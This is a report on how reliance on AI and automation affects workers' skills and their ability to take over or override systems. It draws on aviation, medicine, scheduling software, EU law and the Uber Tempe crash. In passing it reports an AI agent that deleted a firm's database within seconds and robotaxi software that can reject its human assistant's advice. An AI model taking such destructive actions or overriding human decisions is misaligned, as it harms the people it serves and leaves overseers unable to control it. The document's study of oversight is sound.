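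Lower effort and a lack of warm-up are likelier causes of the AI group's worse performance than lost skill, because adults who learned fractions at school don't forget them in 15 minutes. The group without AI had warmed up by solving 11 similar problems by hand. Participants also had little reason to try, since their pay did not depend on their answers, whereas a nurse with a sick patient has much more at stake. Still, the experiment resembles an unexpected outage in one respect, because the AI disappears mid-task and the person has to carry on at once. It does not show whether the effect lasts until the next day or grows with months of use.

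### Hand skills and judgement

Different skills can fade at different rates. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues of airline pilots, who spend much of each flight watching automated systems. The pilots' manual flying skills were largely intact, but they had become worse at mental tasks such as keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Their minds also wandered more.

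This only partly agrees with Bainbridge, who expected operators' control skills to fade along with their knowledge of the plant. It also means a simple check could falsely reassure an airline. A pilot who lands smoothly by hand in a simulator, on a clear day with everything else working, has shown only the part of the skill that lasts. In a real failure, the pilot first has to work out which instrument is wrong.

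The same distinction may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Finding a polyp mainly requires looking carefully, and a doctor who uses AI still guides the camera and watches the screen throughout, so the AI takes over very little of the work. A programmer who hands a whole task to an agent gives up the part that requires understanding, and Shen and Tamkin's engineers were weakest at diagnosing errors, as the pilots were. However, the pilots once had this ability and the engineers had not yet acquired it, so the two results do not directly confirm each other.

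One case from office work is closer to complete automation. Lenharo describes a 2018 study, by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than ten years. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is deskilling in the strict sense, after a far longer period of disuse than any of the colonoscopy studies covered. The study had a single group and no comparison, but forgetting is a much more plausible explanation after ten years than after three months.

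Earlier tools did not always erode skill. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But they also cite research in which people who habitually used satellite navigation had a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years. Generative AI can decide which calculation to do, a decision that a calculator leaves to the student. This is a reason to expect more harm from generative AI, but Margondai and colleagues treat that as an unproven hypothesis.

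### What would settle the matter

Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial that would measure the skilling effect directly, which they call a stepped double wedge. It randomly assigns people to one of four patterns: having AI throughout, never having it, starting to use it at staggered dates, or losing it at staggered dates. On any given date, researchers can compare people who have just lost the AI with people who have never had it. Both groups work in the same season with the same kinds of patients, so a change like the suspension of Polish screening would affect them equally.

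Such a trial must assign each doctor to work either with or without AI throughout, rather than alternating by day, because a doctor who uses AI on Monday is no longer unexposed on Tuesday. It must also be large. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall the size of the Polish one, it would need about 800 examinations in each group. For a fall half that size, it would need about 3,400 in each, and more if results vary a lot between doctors. The method also depends on the AI staying the same throughout and on one person's use of it not affecting colleagues' decisions. Both conditions are doubtful where suppliers update the software and staff discuss their cases.

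To learn why people do worse, researchers would have to keep tracking their performance after the AI is removed. If doctors recover within a few days, or as soon as they know someone will check their work, they had been trying less hard. If they inspect for as long as before but still miss more, and improve only with practice, they had lost skill. Having doctors read the same recorded examinations at each stage would keep differences between patients from affecting the comparison.

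For newcomers, the trial has to begin with their training, because they have no earlier skill to lose. One group would learn with AI and the other without it, and both would later handle the same cases without AI. Some cases should include a fault to diagnose, since a test of routine work could miss the abilities that suffered most among the pilots and programmers.

A comparison group that never uses AI will become harder to find as the tools spread. An employer that has not yet introduced a tool can still create a comparison group by giving staff the tool in random order over a year or two and testing how everyone performs without it during the rollout.

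## How can operators be kept ready to take over?

Whether or not their skills fade, operators who always work with an AI get no practice for when it fails. Employers can provide practice during ordinary work, in a simulator, through drills or by deliberately showing staff faulty outputs. Airlines and their regulators have dealt with this problem the longest.

### Flying by hand

In a 2013 alert, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, reported an increase in manual handling errors, based on an analysis of flight data. It warned that constant use of the autopilot and automatic throttle could weaken a pilot's ability to recover quickly when an aircraft gets into trouble.

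The FAA later gave more detailed advice in *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017). It recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions permit, occasionally for a whole departure and arrival, and let them practise with different parts of the automation switched off. The captain decides when, considering weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. The FAA advises against blanket rules, such as never flying by hand at night, and against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless the quotas rest on scientific evidence. This suggests that the FAA knew of no established figure for how much practice is enough.

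Pilots seem to agree that they can lose manual flying skills without regular practice. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations*, an advisory from a regional safety group for the Americas, reports this as the overall view of the 5,650 respondents to a survey by the airline association IATA. The finding is professional opinion, and it doesn't show how fast the skills fade or how much practice preserves them. The concern extends to private pilots. AVweb's *FAA Wants GA Hand Flying Skills Checked* reports that the FAA has directed instructors to make sure these pilots can fly by hand if the automation fails.

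Hand flying in good conditions is limited preparation for taking over because it exercises hand control more than the diagnosis and planning that had deteriorated in Casner's study of airline pilots. Regular unaided work did not reliably protect colonoscopists either, whose performance fell in Poland but not in Japan.

Working without the AI can also make the service worse. If the AI finds growths that a doctor would miss, a growth may go undetected in a patient examined on a practice day. A hospital can reduce that risk by running the AI in the background and showing its findings only after the doctor has finished looking.

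### Simulators and drills

Some failures are too dangerous to practise on the job. In a simulator, pilots can practise handling emergencies in one afternoon that they might not see in a career. The training that the FAA requires of airlines now also covers loss of reliable airspeed and recovery from stalls and bounced landings.

AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, recommends that hospitals learn from aviation, where early automation led to missed warnings, excessive trust and lost manual skills. It credits research, redesign and training with reducing these problems, but acknowledges that clinicians may receive new AI tools with minimal explanation; hospitals that explain so little are unlikely to offer simulator training.

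Simulated failures also have to resemble real ones. Aircraft makers know many of the ways an instrument can fail, but an AI model may fail differently after each update. Employers can at least replay past incidents. A robotaxi company could have its remote assistants practice with the surge of requests from the San Francisco blackout, and a software team could use a copy of a database to practice responding to its deletion.

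A fallback drill tests the whole workplace as well as the individual. *The Hidden Safety Risk of AI*, an opinion article in Occupational Health & Safety, urges employers to rehearse working without the AI and with incomplete data, and to ask what 30 days without the AI would reveal. Suppose a ward with 24 patients switches off its sepsis alerts for a day. If checking each patient by hand takes five minutes every four hours, the checks take 12 hours of nursing time. The drill would show whether the ward can spare those hours. One nurse could still monitor the software's alerts to keep patients safe and to tell the others afterward whom they missed.

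Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025) point out in *Human Resilience in the AI Era* that the person best able to help may be busy when the system fails. They recommend that teams rehearse passing difficult cases to colleagues, because a team that sends them all to one specialist may look well coordinated but be fragile.

There is little direct evidence on how well such drills work. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi cite an analysis of 37 studies of general resilience training at work, which found an average benefit of about a quarter of a standard deviation soon after the training and less than a tenth later. Those programmes were not about AI failures, but the decline is a reason to repeat drills.

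### Practice on faulty outputs

The most relevant experiments tested people who had seen an automated aid fail during training. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and suggested a repair. The students could check its diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and other readings, but had to click to see each one.

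All the students were told that the aid might fail. For half of them, it failed to report two of ten faults during training, and the experimenter then told them how many faults they had detected. These students later checked the readings more often while the aid was reporting no problem, at 19 clicks a minute compared with 14 for the other students.

In the main test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% failed to respond before the system reached an extreme state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses during training. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had learned almost as much from one real miss as the second had from training, but on a hospital ward that first miss could kill a patient.

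The benefit did not carry over to another kind of failure. The aid misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. A fifth of those students had looked at all the readings needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite training. People trained with false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful when the aid was silent.

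In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) discuss these results alongside another 2008 experiment, by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, in which 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Across the two experiments, participants who followed wrong advice had generally checked too little, and this tendency was stronger in those who had never seen the aid fail. Manzey and colleagues' own work suggests that experiencing a failure changes behaviour more than a run of correct outputs does.

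*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, is more pessimistic, concluding that simple practice cannot overcome complacency and that training cannot prevent automation bias, in novices or experts. The experiments are compatible with that if "prevent" means "eliminate", since 18% of the trained students still missed each silent failure. They were also few, and the test followed the training on the same day, so nobody knows whether the benefit would have lasted a month.

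Training should include every kind of failure that matters in the job. A nurse needs practice with cases where the system fails to raise an alert, as well as with false alerts. Someone who supervises coding agents needs practice with commands that look harmless because the mistake was made several steps earlier.

### Planted errors

Employers can also deliberately insert faulty outputs into everyday work. At many airports, X-ray machines occasionally add the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag. Once the screener has responded, the machine reveals that the threat was false. Screeners therefore see threats more often, which should counter the tendency to miss rare targets. Their employer also learns what share of these false threats they catch.

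A clinic could do the same with AI-drafted letters to patients. Suppose it plants 60 errors and staff catch 45. The estimated catch rate is 75%, and the margin of error follows from the usual formula for a proportion:

standard error = √(0.75 × 0.25 / 60) ≈ 0.056, or 5.6 points

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 64% to 86%.

A clinic can use this estimate to judge how many errors its staff missed. If they log 40 genuine corrections in a month and their catch rate is 75%, the drafts contained about 53 errors and staff missed about 13. Across the interval, the number missed ranges from about 7 to about 22.

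Narrowing the interval to five points on either side would take nearly 290 planted errors. If one letter in 100 contains a planted error and each staff member reads 50 letters a day, one person would need 120 working days to see even 60. A clinic can therefore measure a whole team's catch rate much sooner than an individual's.

The calculation also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If staff catch 75% of planted errors but only 50% of real ones, 40 corrections mean they missed another 40. The clinic could plant copies of the AI's past mistakes, but it knows only about those somebody noticed, so its collection will leave out many of the hardest to spot. Planting also makes errors more common. If the AI makes one mistake in 1,000 letters and the clinic plants ten more, staff meet errors 11 times as often and will probably read more carefully. The measured catch rate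 then holds only while the planting continues.

Planted errors take up time, and when staff miss one, someone has to remove it before it reaches a patient. Planted errors can also damage trust. Bahner and colleagues cite studies in which a single failure sharply reduced people's trust in automation, and staff who distrust a good system may reject its correct advice. Staff may also dismiss a real error as another test, or resent the tests if managers use the results to punish them.

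### What hospitals are doing

By late 2026 hospitals were adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement, as Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*. Banner Health, a US hospital system, examines every AI tool before it reaches trainees, according to Dyrda (2026), in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*. Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, said that "everybody is uncomfortable" when the AI is not there, and that part of the job is to decide which skills clinicians need to retain. Tanner (2026) quotes Poon in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*

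*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) lists more specific measures from a 2026 article in the medical journal *JAMA*. Hospitals can keep some settings free of AI, require a minimum number of unaided cases before granting access to a tool, introduce tools in stages, or have clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's.

Requiring trainees to handle a minimum number of cases without AI helps them learn a skill, but does nothing to maintain it ten years later. AI-free settings can maintain it if the cases there are hard enough. The argument for protecting beginners is stronger, because there is better evidence that AI can interfere with learning than that experienced doctors forget their skills.

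Radiologists face this question early because AI can already interpret images for them. In an interview with Diagnostic Imaging, the radiologist Joseph Cavallo argued that trainees need both an "ironclad skill set" and a good grasp of AI. In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, Wu (2026) sees little reason for radiologists to keep doing repetitive tasks that AI can do reliably. But Wu argues that to delegate a task safely, people must understand it well enough to recognise the machine's mistakes. Wu also notes that CT and MRI made some skills for reading conventional X-rays less important. A hospital that tried to preserve every old skill would spend training time on some that its doctors no longer need.

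### A stress test for people who rely on AI

To find out whether any of these measures work, employers need a way to compare how people cope when an AI deteriorates. Liu (2026) proposed one in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*. The tester chooses a result, such as correct diagnoses, and measures it before the test. The tester then makes the AI's advice worse in a planned way and tracks how far performance falls and whether it recovers. The main score is the average share of their earlier performance that people keep.

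Liu applied this to data from an earlier chess experiment. For some participants, the AI's advice was 80% correct for the first 20 trials and 20% correct for the last ten. They chose a good move 69.6% of the time just before the change, 20.8% in the next five trials and 32.8% in the final five. They therefore kept 30% and then 47% of their earlier performance, which averages to a score of 38.5%. Their initial choices, made before they saw the advice, did not show the same drop.

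The score exaggerates the damage from bad advice, because part of the fall came from losing the good advice that had helped people before the change. Comparing their results after the change with how well they play alone would show how much the bad advice hurt them.

A second version of the test uses single wrong recommendations and compares people's answers before and after they see the advice. Among 223 people with an average of about 15 years' experience in dermatology, accuracy on such cases fell from 51% to 44%. In a similar test on judging art, where most participants were not experts, it fell from 51% to 34%. The people who best resisted wrong advice in the art test tended to do worse when the advice was right. Liu therefore recommends that testers also measure performance with good advice, since an operator who ignores the AI altogether would otherwise look resilient.

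A tutorial in another experiment helped people judge their own performance more accurately, but it did not help them perform better when the AI was wrong. An employer who tested only whether staff understood their limits would have considered the tutorial a success.

Liu's analysis covered five existing experiments with 1,074 participants in total, and none tested a fallback drill. The ten chess trials after the change were also too few to show how far people would eventually recover. The obvious next step is to give the test to staff with and without practice on faulty outputs.

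### Why employers may invest too little

Practice costs money every week, but the failure it prepares workers for may be years away. Trained workers can also take their skills to another employer. Singh and colleagues built a mathematical model of the decision whether to pay for practice in June 2026.

The model has two periods. A worker's skill, *s*, is the share of tasks the worker would complete correctly alone. The AI's capability, *α*, is the share it completes correctly when it works, and *π* is the chance that it fails. The firm chooses *h*, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much of the work it routes through the worker. Singh and colleagues focus on workers less skilled than the AI, so involving them lowers output:

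output while the AI works = α + δh(s − α)

Here *δ* measures how strongly the worker's involvement affects the result. When the AI fails, the worker does the task alone, and output equals *s*. The worker's skill in the next period is:

next skill = s + (1 − π)[h(φπ + γ) − γ](α − s)

Skill fades at rate *γ* while the AI does the work, and an involved worker learns at rate *φ*. Skill stays constant when *h* equals γ / (φπ + γ). This value of *h* rises as the AI becomes more reliable, because the worker has fewer failures to practise on.

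The firm maximises its revenue minus wages over both periods. In the second period, it has no later period to prepare for, so it leaves everything to the AI. In the first, it involves the worker only if the skill the worker gains will be valuable enough when the AI fails later.

The table shows an example with an AI that completes 80% of tasks and a worker who would complete 60%. The rates (φ = 0.5, γ = 0.3, δ = 0.05) come from one of Singh and colleagues' illustrations, and the last two columns compare full involvement with none.

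| Chance that the AI fails | Involvement needed to keep skill constant | Tasks lost now, per 100 | Tasks gained later, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| 10% | 86% | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 1% | 98% | 0.99 | 0.06 |

Practice pays for itself at a failure rate of 20%. At 10% it does not, even before the firm counts the higher wages of a more skilled worker. At 1%, it would pay for itself only if a task done correctly during a failure were worth more than 16 times an ordinary one. That may well be true of recognising sepsis. But if patients bear most of the harm from a missed case, the hospital's accounts will understate the value of practice, and the hospital will provide too little of it.

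In the model, wages determine which workers the firm keeps in practice. The output the firm gives up when a worker practises and the skill the worker gains are both proportional to the gap between worker and AI, so the gap cancels out. But each further gain in skill raises pay by more than the last, so the firm builds skill only up to a target level. It gives the most practice to the least skilled workers, who are furthest below the target, and lets the skills of those well above it fade.

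This changes when workers can move between two firms that pay the same wages. A job that builds skill leads to higher pay later, so a firm can attract staff by offering practice. It then has reason to favour the most skilled of the workers who are still below the AI's level. Involving them reduces output only slightly because they are nearly as good as the AI, and extra skill raises their future pay the most.

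Worker mobility doesn't necessarily lead to more practice overall. If workers care little about what a job will teach them, firms invest less in training than they would if nobody could leave, because a competitor may get the benefit. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, one firm trains its workers fully, while an otherwise identical firm trains none and later hires from the same pool. The second firm earns almost 4% more per worker.

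These results depend on the model's assumption that a worker less skilled than the AI can only make its output worse while it is running. Yet the call workers in Allegheny County corrected many wrong scores because they had information the software lacked, and a firm that counted such corrections would have more reason to keep people involved. The model also assumes that everyone can see when the AI fails, so it describes an outage better than a plausible wrong answer. Finally, it assumes that workers can practise only on real tasks. A cheap simulator could preserve their skill without lowering output, which would make the investment worthwhile at much lower failure rates.

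In the model, people learn most from an AI that works part of the time and fails part of the time. Singh and colleagues found that some effects of reliability weaken or disappear if people learn only from failures or only from working alongside the AI. The assumption of fixed wages seems to matter less, since the main results held in a numerical study that let firms offer bonuses. Nobody has yet tested the model's predictions on real firms.

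### When trained people are not the best reserve

If the AI fails only 1% of the time, the worker in the table would have to stay involved in 98% of the work to keep the same level of skill. The AI would then save the employer little labour, and another kind of reserve may be cheaper and safer.

At an event Tanner covered, Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, described an old worry of this kind. Younger surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery did not know how to open the abdomen, and Chehade wondered how they would deal with complications. Over 15 to 20 years, the technology improved until surgeons could handle many of those complications, though not all, without open surgery. The old skill became less necessary, but patients who had complications in the meantime still needed surgeons who had it.

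People are also too slow for some failures. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, give the example of a power grid that must balance its load within milliseconds. In that case they accept full automation within fixed safety limits, and they mention standards that allow conventional, non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. They still want people in charge of unforeseen crises, and call for substantial investment in simulator training and exercises to prepare them.

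A second system is a good backup only if it doesn't fail along with the first. If each fails 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both will fail together in about 1 in 10,000 cases. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as a power cut or a bad data feed, that rises to about 11 in 10,000. Two copies of the same model may share far more than a tenth of their failures. A simple rule that rejects any dose above a fixed limit is less capable than a second AI but less likely to repeat the first one's mistake.

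Shutting down works where stopping is safe and someone or something can tell when to stop. An office can hold its letters until the next day. A robotaxi can stop, but stopping in front of a fire station creates a new danger, and an aircraft in flight has to keep flying. A hospital ward has to keep caring for patients when its sepsis software fails. A second alert program could take over, but if the first fails by no longer sending alerts, someone or something has to detect the failure before staff know they need the second.

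## Who may overrule or stop an AI system, and can they do so in practice?

Even skilled operators with time to spare can do little about a failing AI system if their employer won't let them act. A few years ago Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI flagged possible sepsis, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart had seen a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that, because her kidneys were failing, extra fluid could flood her lungs. The charge nurse insisted, citing the alert, but Hart refused. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, a physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine instead, which raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

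An override is a human decision to reject, replace or stop an AI system's output or action. The hospital would not comment on the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement. By that account Hart was free to disagree, but his objection succeeded because a physician happened to be close enough to hear it.

### What an operator needs in order to override

An operator needs time to examine a case before overruling an AI system. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy still requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Kaiser says that decisions remain with its care teams, but under this policy nurses must spend time on an alert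 before they may reject it.

The operator also needs a control that works. In *AI Comes for Nursing*, Wells and Park describe Susan, a composite nurse who asks not to work a particular night, spends the week looking for someone on staff who can override the scheduling software, finds nobody, and turns up for the shift. The owner of PocketOS had the right to stop the agent that deleted his database, but the deletion took nine seconds, too little time for any control to help him. A robotaxi's remote assistant doesn't have final authority either, because the software can reject the assistant's advice.

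Knowing the case matters just as much, and so does having some idea of why the system produced its output. In 2023 UC Davis Health, a university health system in California, gave patients on one cancer ward the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there and a union representative, said nurses could tell from its alerts that something had changed, but the alerts were too vague to act on. The health system dropped the device after a pilot of about a year because it offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. Suchi Saria, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argues that tools should identify the signals behind each alert. In Hart's case, the charge nurse could have used that information to check whether the software had taken the woman's kidneys into account.

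Operators have to be able to disagree without being punished. The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026) reports complaints from nurses who answer Kaiser's advice lines that monitoring tools and AI put speed and savings ahead of safety. Seven current and former nurses said that managers routinely criticize anyone who spends more than 15 minutes on a call, according to KVIA's *Nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care worse* (2026). A nurse who suspects that a caller is sicker than the first answers suggest has to ask more questions, which makes the call longer.

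Seven nurses are too few to show how common this is, but tracking itself is widespread. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) reports a survey in which 65% of hospital nursing professionals said their behaviour was tracked. Many nurses also distrust the motives behind new technology. *Risky Business*, an article by National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, reports a winter 2024 survey of 2,300 members in which 60% disagreed that their hospitals would put patient safety first when introducing it. Union members may be more critical than other nurses. Neither figure shows whether nurses who feel watched override AI less often. A hospital could find out by comparing how often nurses dismiss alerts before and after it starts tracking them.

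### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many used in employment, education, credit and law enforcement. Article 14 deals mainly with how the provider, usually the developer, designs the system. People must be able to oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable those people to:

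- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, but Article 26 does not require their consent.

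Together, the two articles cover much of what Hart needed. The provider must supply the control and the information, and the hospital must supply the training and the authority. The articles are less clear about whether operators must have enough time. "Necessary support" could include enough staff to make checking possible, but Article 26 sets no minimum and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The Act protects people who report breaches of its rules, but has no equivalent protection for an operator whose manager resents a correct and legal override.

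Article 14 sets one much stricter rule, for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Separate confirmation matters because adding a second crew member did not help in Skitka's experiments, and two people who judge independently have less opportunity to leave the work to each other.

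Neither article's requirements apply to high-risk systems yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) include AI used in employment. They will apply to high-risk AI embedded in products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry.

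### State laws in the United States

An American clinician who rejects an AI system's advice must rely largely on state law for protection, and some of that law predates these tools. Under the Texas Occupations Code, a nurse may refuse to do something to a patient that would violate the state's nursing rules, and the employer may not punish the refusal. The nurse must give that reason when refusing. A Texas nurse in Hart's position could use this protection, because giving fluids to a patient whose body cannot clear them might well breach a nurse's duty of care. It would be less useful to a nurse who thinks a risk score is a little too high.

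Under California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, health insurers may use AI to review requests for treatment, but only a physician or another qualified, licensed professional may decide that care is not medically necessary. The law does not settle what happens to a reviewer who disagrees with the software more often than the insurer would like.

California's legislature also passed a bill, SB 7, that would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. The bill concerned a different kind of AI from the sepsis software, but a nurse who uses the sepsis software can also be subject to the other kind. A nurse who knows that software is tracking minutes and absences may be less willing to take an extra ten minutes to question an alert.

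### The dispute over Timpani

Such a conflict has been growing at HCA Healthcare, the largest for-profit hospital chain in the US. Its scheduling software, Timpani, generates schedules from nurses' skills and preferences, expected patient numbers and costs. More than 130 HCA hospitals use it, according to company figures in El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Spanish. The schedules affect how many nurses are on a ward when some other system fails, and how tired they are.

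Twenter (2026) reported in October, in *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool*, that nurses at several hospitals had complained of ignored shift preferences and staffing problems. Nurses quoted in the Bloomberg story said the scheduling software had made them work six shifts in a row. 1199SEIU, a union negotiating with 19 HCA hospitals in Florida, alleges in *Workers Address Affordability Crisis & AI Overreach To Kick Off Contract Negotiations* (2026) that workers have been denied paid leave, lost shifts and wages, and received disciplinary marks that managers hardly knew about.

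HCA and National Nurses United disagree about who makes staffing decisions. The union's *Nurses hold nationwide civil disobedience actions to demand ‘Palantir Out!’* claims that Timpani takes these decisions away from local managers and gives them to "an anonymous office in Nashville", where HCA has its headquarters. HCA says nursing leaders remain in charge. MEDITECH, a maker of hospital records software, describes a nurse leader reviewing each final schedule "to ensure human oversight". In HCA Healthcare's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025), a nursing director in Tennessee recalls promising her team she would check the schedules for machine errors. The company also reports that nurses who asked for a day off got it 98% of the time.

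Both accounts could be accurate. A director may read every schedule but need someone else's approval to change it, or may have the power to change it at one hospital and not at another. The 98% figure does not resolve the disagreement. MEDITECH gives it for the first nine hospitals, before most of the expansion. Even if it still holds, 7,000 workers who each ask for four days off would receive 560 refusals in total. The figure also covers only requests for days off, while many complaints concern cancelled shifts, schedule changes and discipline.

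Reviewing a schedule also takes time. A unit with 40 nurses who each work three shifts a week has 720 shifts to fill in six weeks. If a leader spends 20 seconds on each, the review takes four hours. HCA says that Timpani has saved its nursing leaders hundreds of hours, enough for many such reviews if they use the time that way.

Each side has reasons to present the facts selectively. The unions want better contracts, and National Nurses United is also campaigning against Palantir, the data company involved in the software, over its work for immigration enforcement. HCA's evidence comes from its own magazine and an account by a supplier. The two sides could test their claims with records HCA probably has of how many shifts local leaders changed after the software assigned them, how many of those changes stood, and how long nurses waited for an answer to an appeal. The public dispute continued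 into December, with nurses from HCA hospitals planning a protest in Tampa on 2 December. WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026) reports their claim that the company aims to cut staff.

Some of this could be avoided if nurses helped to choose and design such tools. HCA says it consulted its staff before it built Timpani. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, worries that companies often develop clinical tools without nurses' input and leave nurses no part in governing them. He told Hagland (2026), in *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, that a hospital redesigning its emergency department should involve a triage nurse as well as a nurse who specialises in software.

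### Responsibility without authority

An operator who cannot change a system's behaviour may still have to answer for it. At Mount Sinai's cardiac catheterisation lab in New York, an AI agent called Sofiya now phones patients to prepare them for a stenting procedure, which nurses used to do. The lab's director says the agent saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months. Denash Forbes, who has been a nurse at Mount Sinai for 37 years, told the city council that nurses still have to check the agent's work. A nurse who checks the record of a call knows less about whether the patient understood the instruction to stop eating than a nurse who made the call would, but may well be the first person anyone questions if the patient arrives having eaten.

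A nurse can also be blamed for either choice. If Hart had given the fluids and the woman's lungs had filled, an investigator could have asked why an experienced nurse ignored the catheter. If he had refused and she had died of sepsis, the investigator would have asked why he ignored the alert. Refusing is harder to defend, because the alert and the protocol are both on record and the nurse's bedside impression may not be. A nurse who worries mainly about blame therefore has a reason to follow the software.

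In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) describes how people can be blamed for the failure of a system over which they had limited control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Elish developed the idea from older accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both cases, early public accounts focused more on operators' mistakes than on the confusing equipment they had to use.

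### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It kept reclassifying her and could not predict her path. When it calculated that a collision was imminent, a feature meant to prevent needless hard braking delayed its response by one second. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

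Vasquez had spent much of the trip looking down and looked up about a second before the crash. The board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. It named Vasquez's distraction by a mobile phone as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor assessment of risks, its weak supervision of drivers and its failure to deal with their tendency to stop paying attention.

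A prosecutor announced in March 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and received three years of supervised probation.

The case fits Elish's description, though Vasquez had more power to intervene than many operators do. She had a brake pedal, a steering wheel and an explicit duty to use them, and the board's finding about the phone means that she was not simply a scapegoat. But she had no realistic way to stay alert night after night in a car that usually drove itself without trouble. Bainbridge had described that weakness 35 years earlier, yet Uber removed the second person from the car. The criminal case dealt with the driver's lapse but not with the braking delay or the staffing decision, which would have been just as dangerous with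 a different driver.

A manager who writes "the operator remains responsible" into a procedure should be able to name the moment when the operator could change the outcome, and what sign would prompt them to act. If there is no such moment, the manager has shifted blame to the operator without making the system safer.

### Overrides that make decisions worse

Hart was right about the fluids, but people who reject a machine's advice can also be wrong. The best evidence comes from American courts, where judges often see a computer-generated estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime.

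Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. These overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody can observe whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have misbehaved if released, so the researchers developed statistical methods to address this. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random.

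The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to dramatic details of a case. Hart's objection was useful because it relied on a catheter he could see and a known danger of the treatment. A nurse who rejected the alert because the last three were false would have had weaker grounds.

Whether overrides help depends on which cases people choose. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases:

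| Operator's approach | Cases overridden | AI would have been right in | Operator is right in | Correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 | – | – | 90 |
| Overrides on a hunch | 20 | 17 | 12 | 85 |
| Overrides with new information | 5 | 1 | 4 | 93 |

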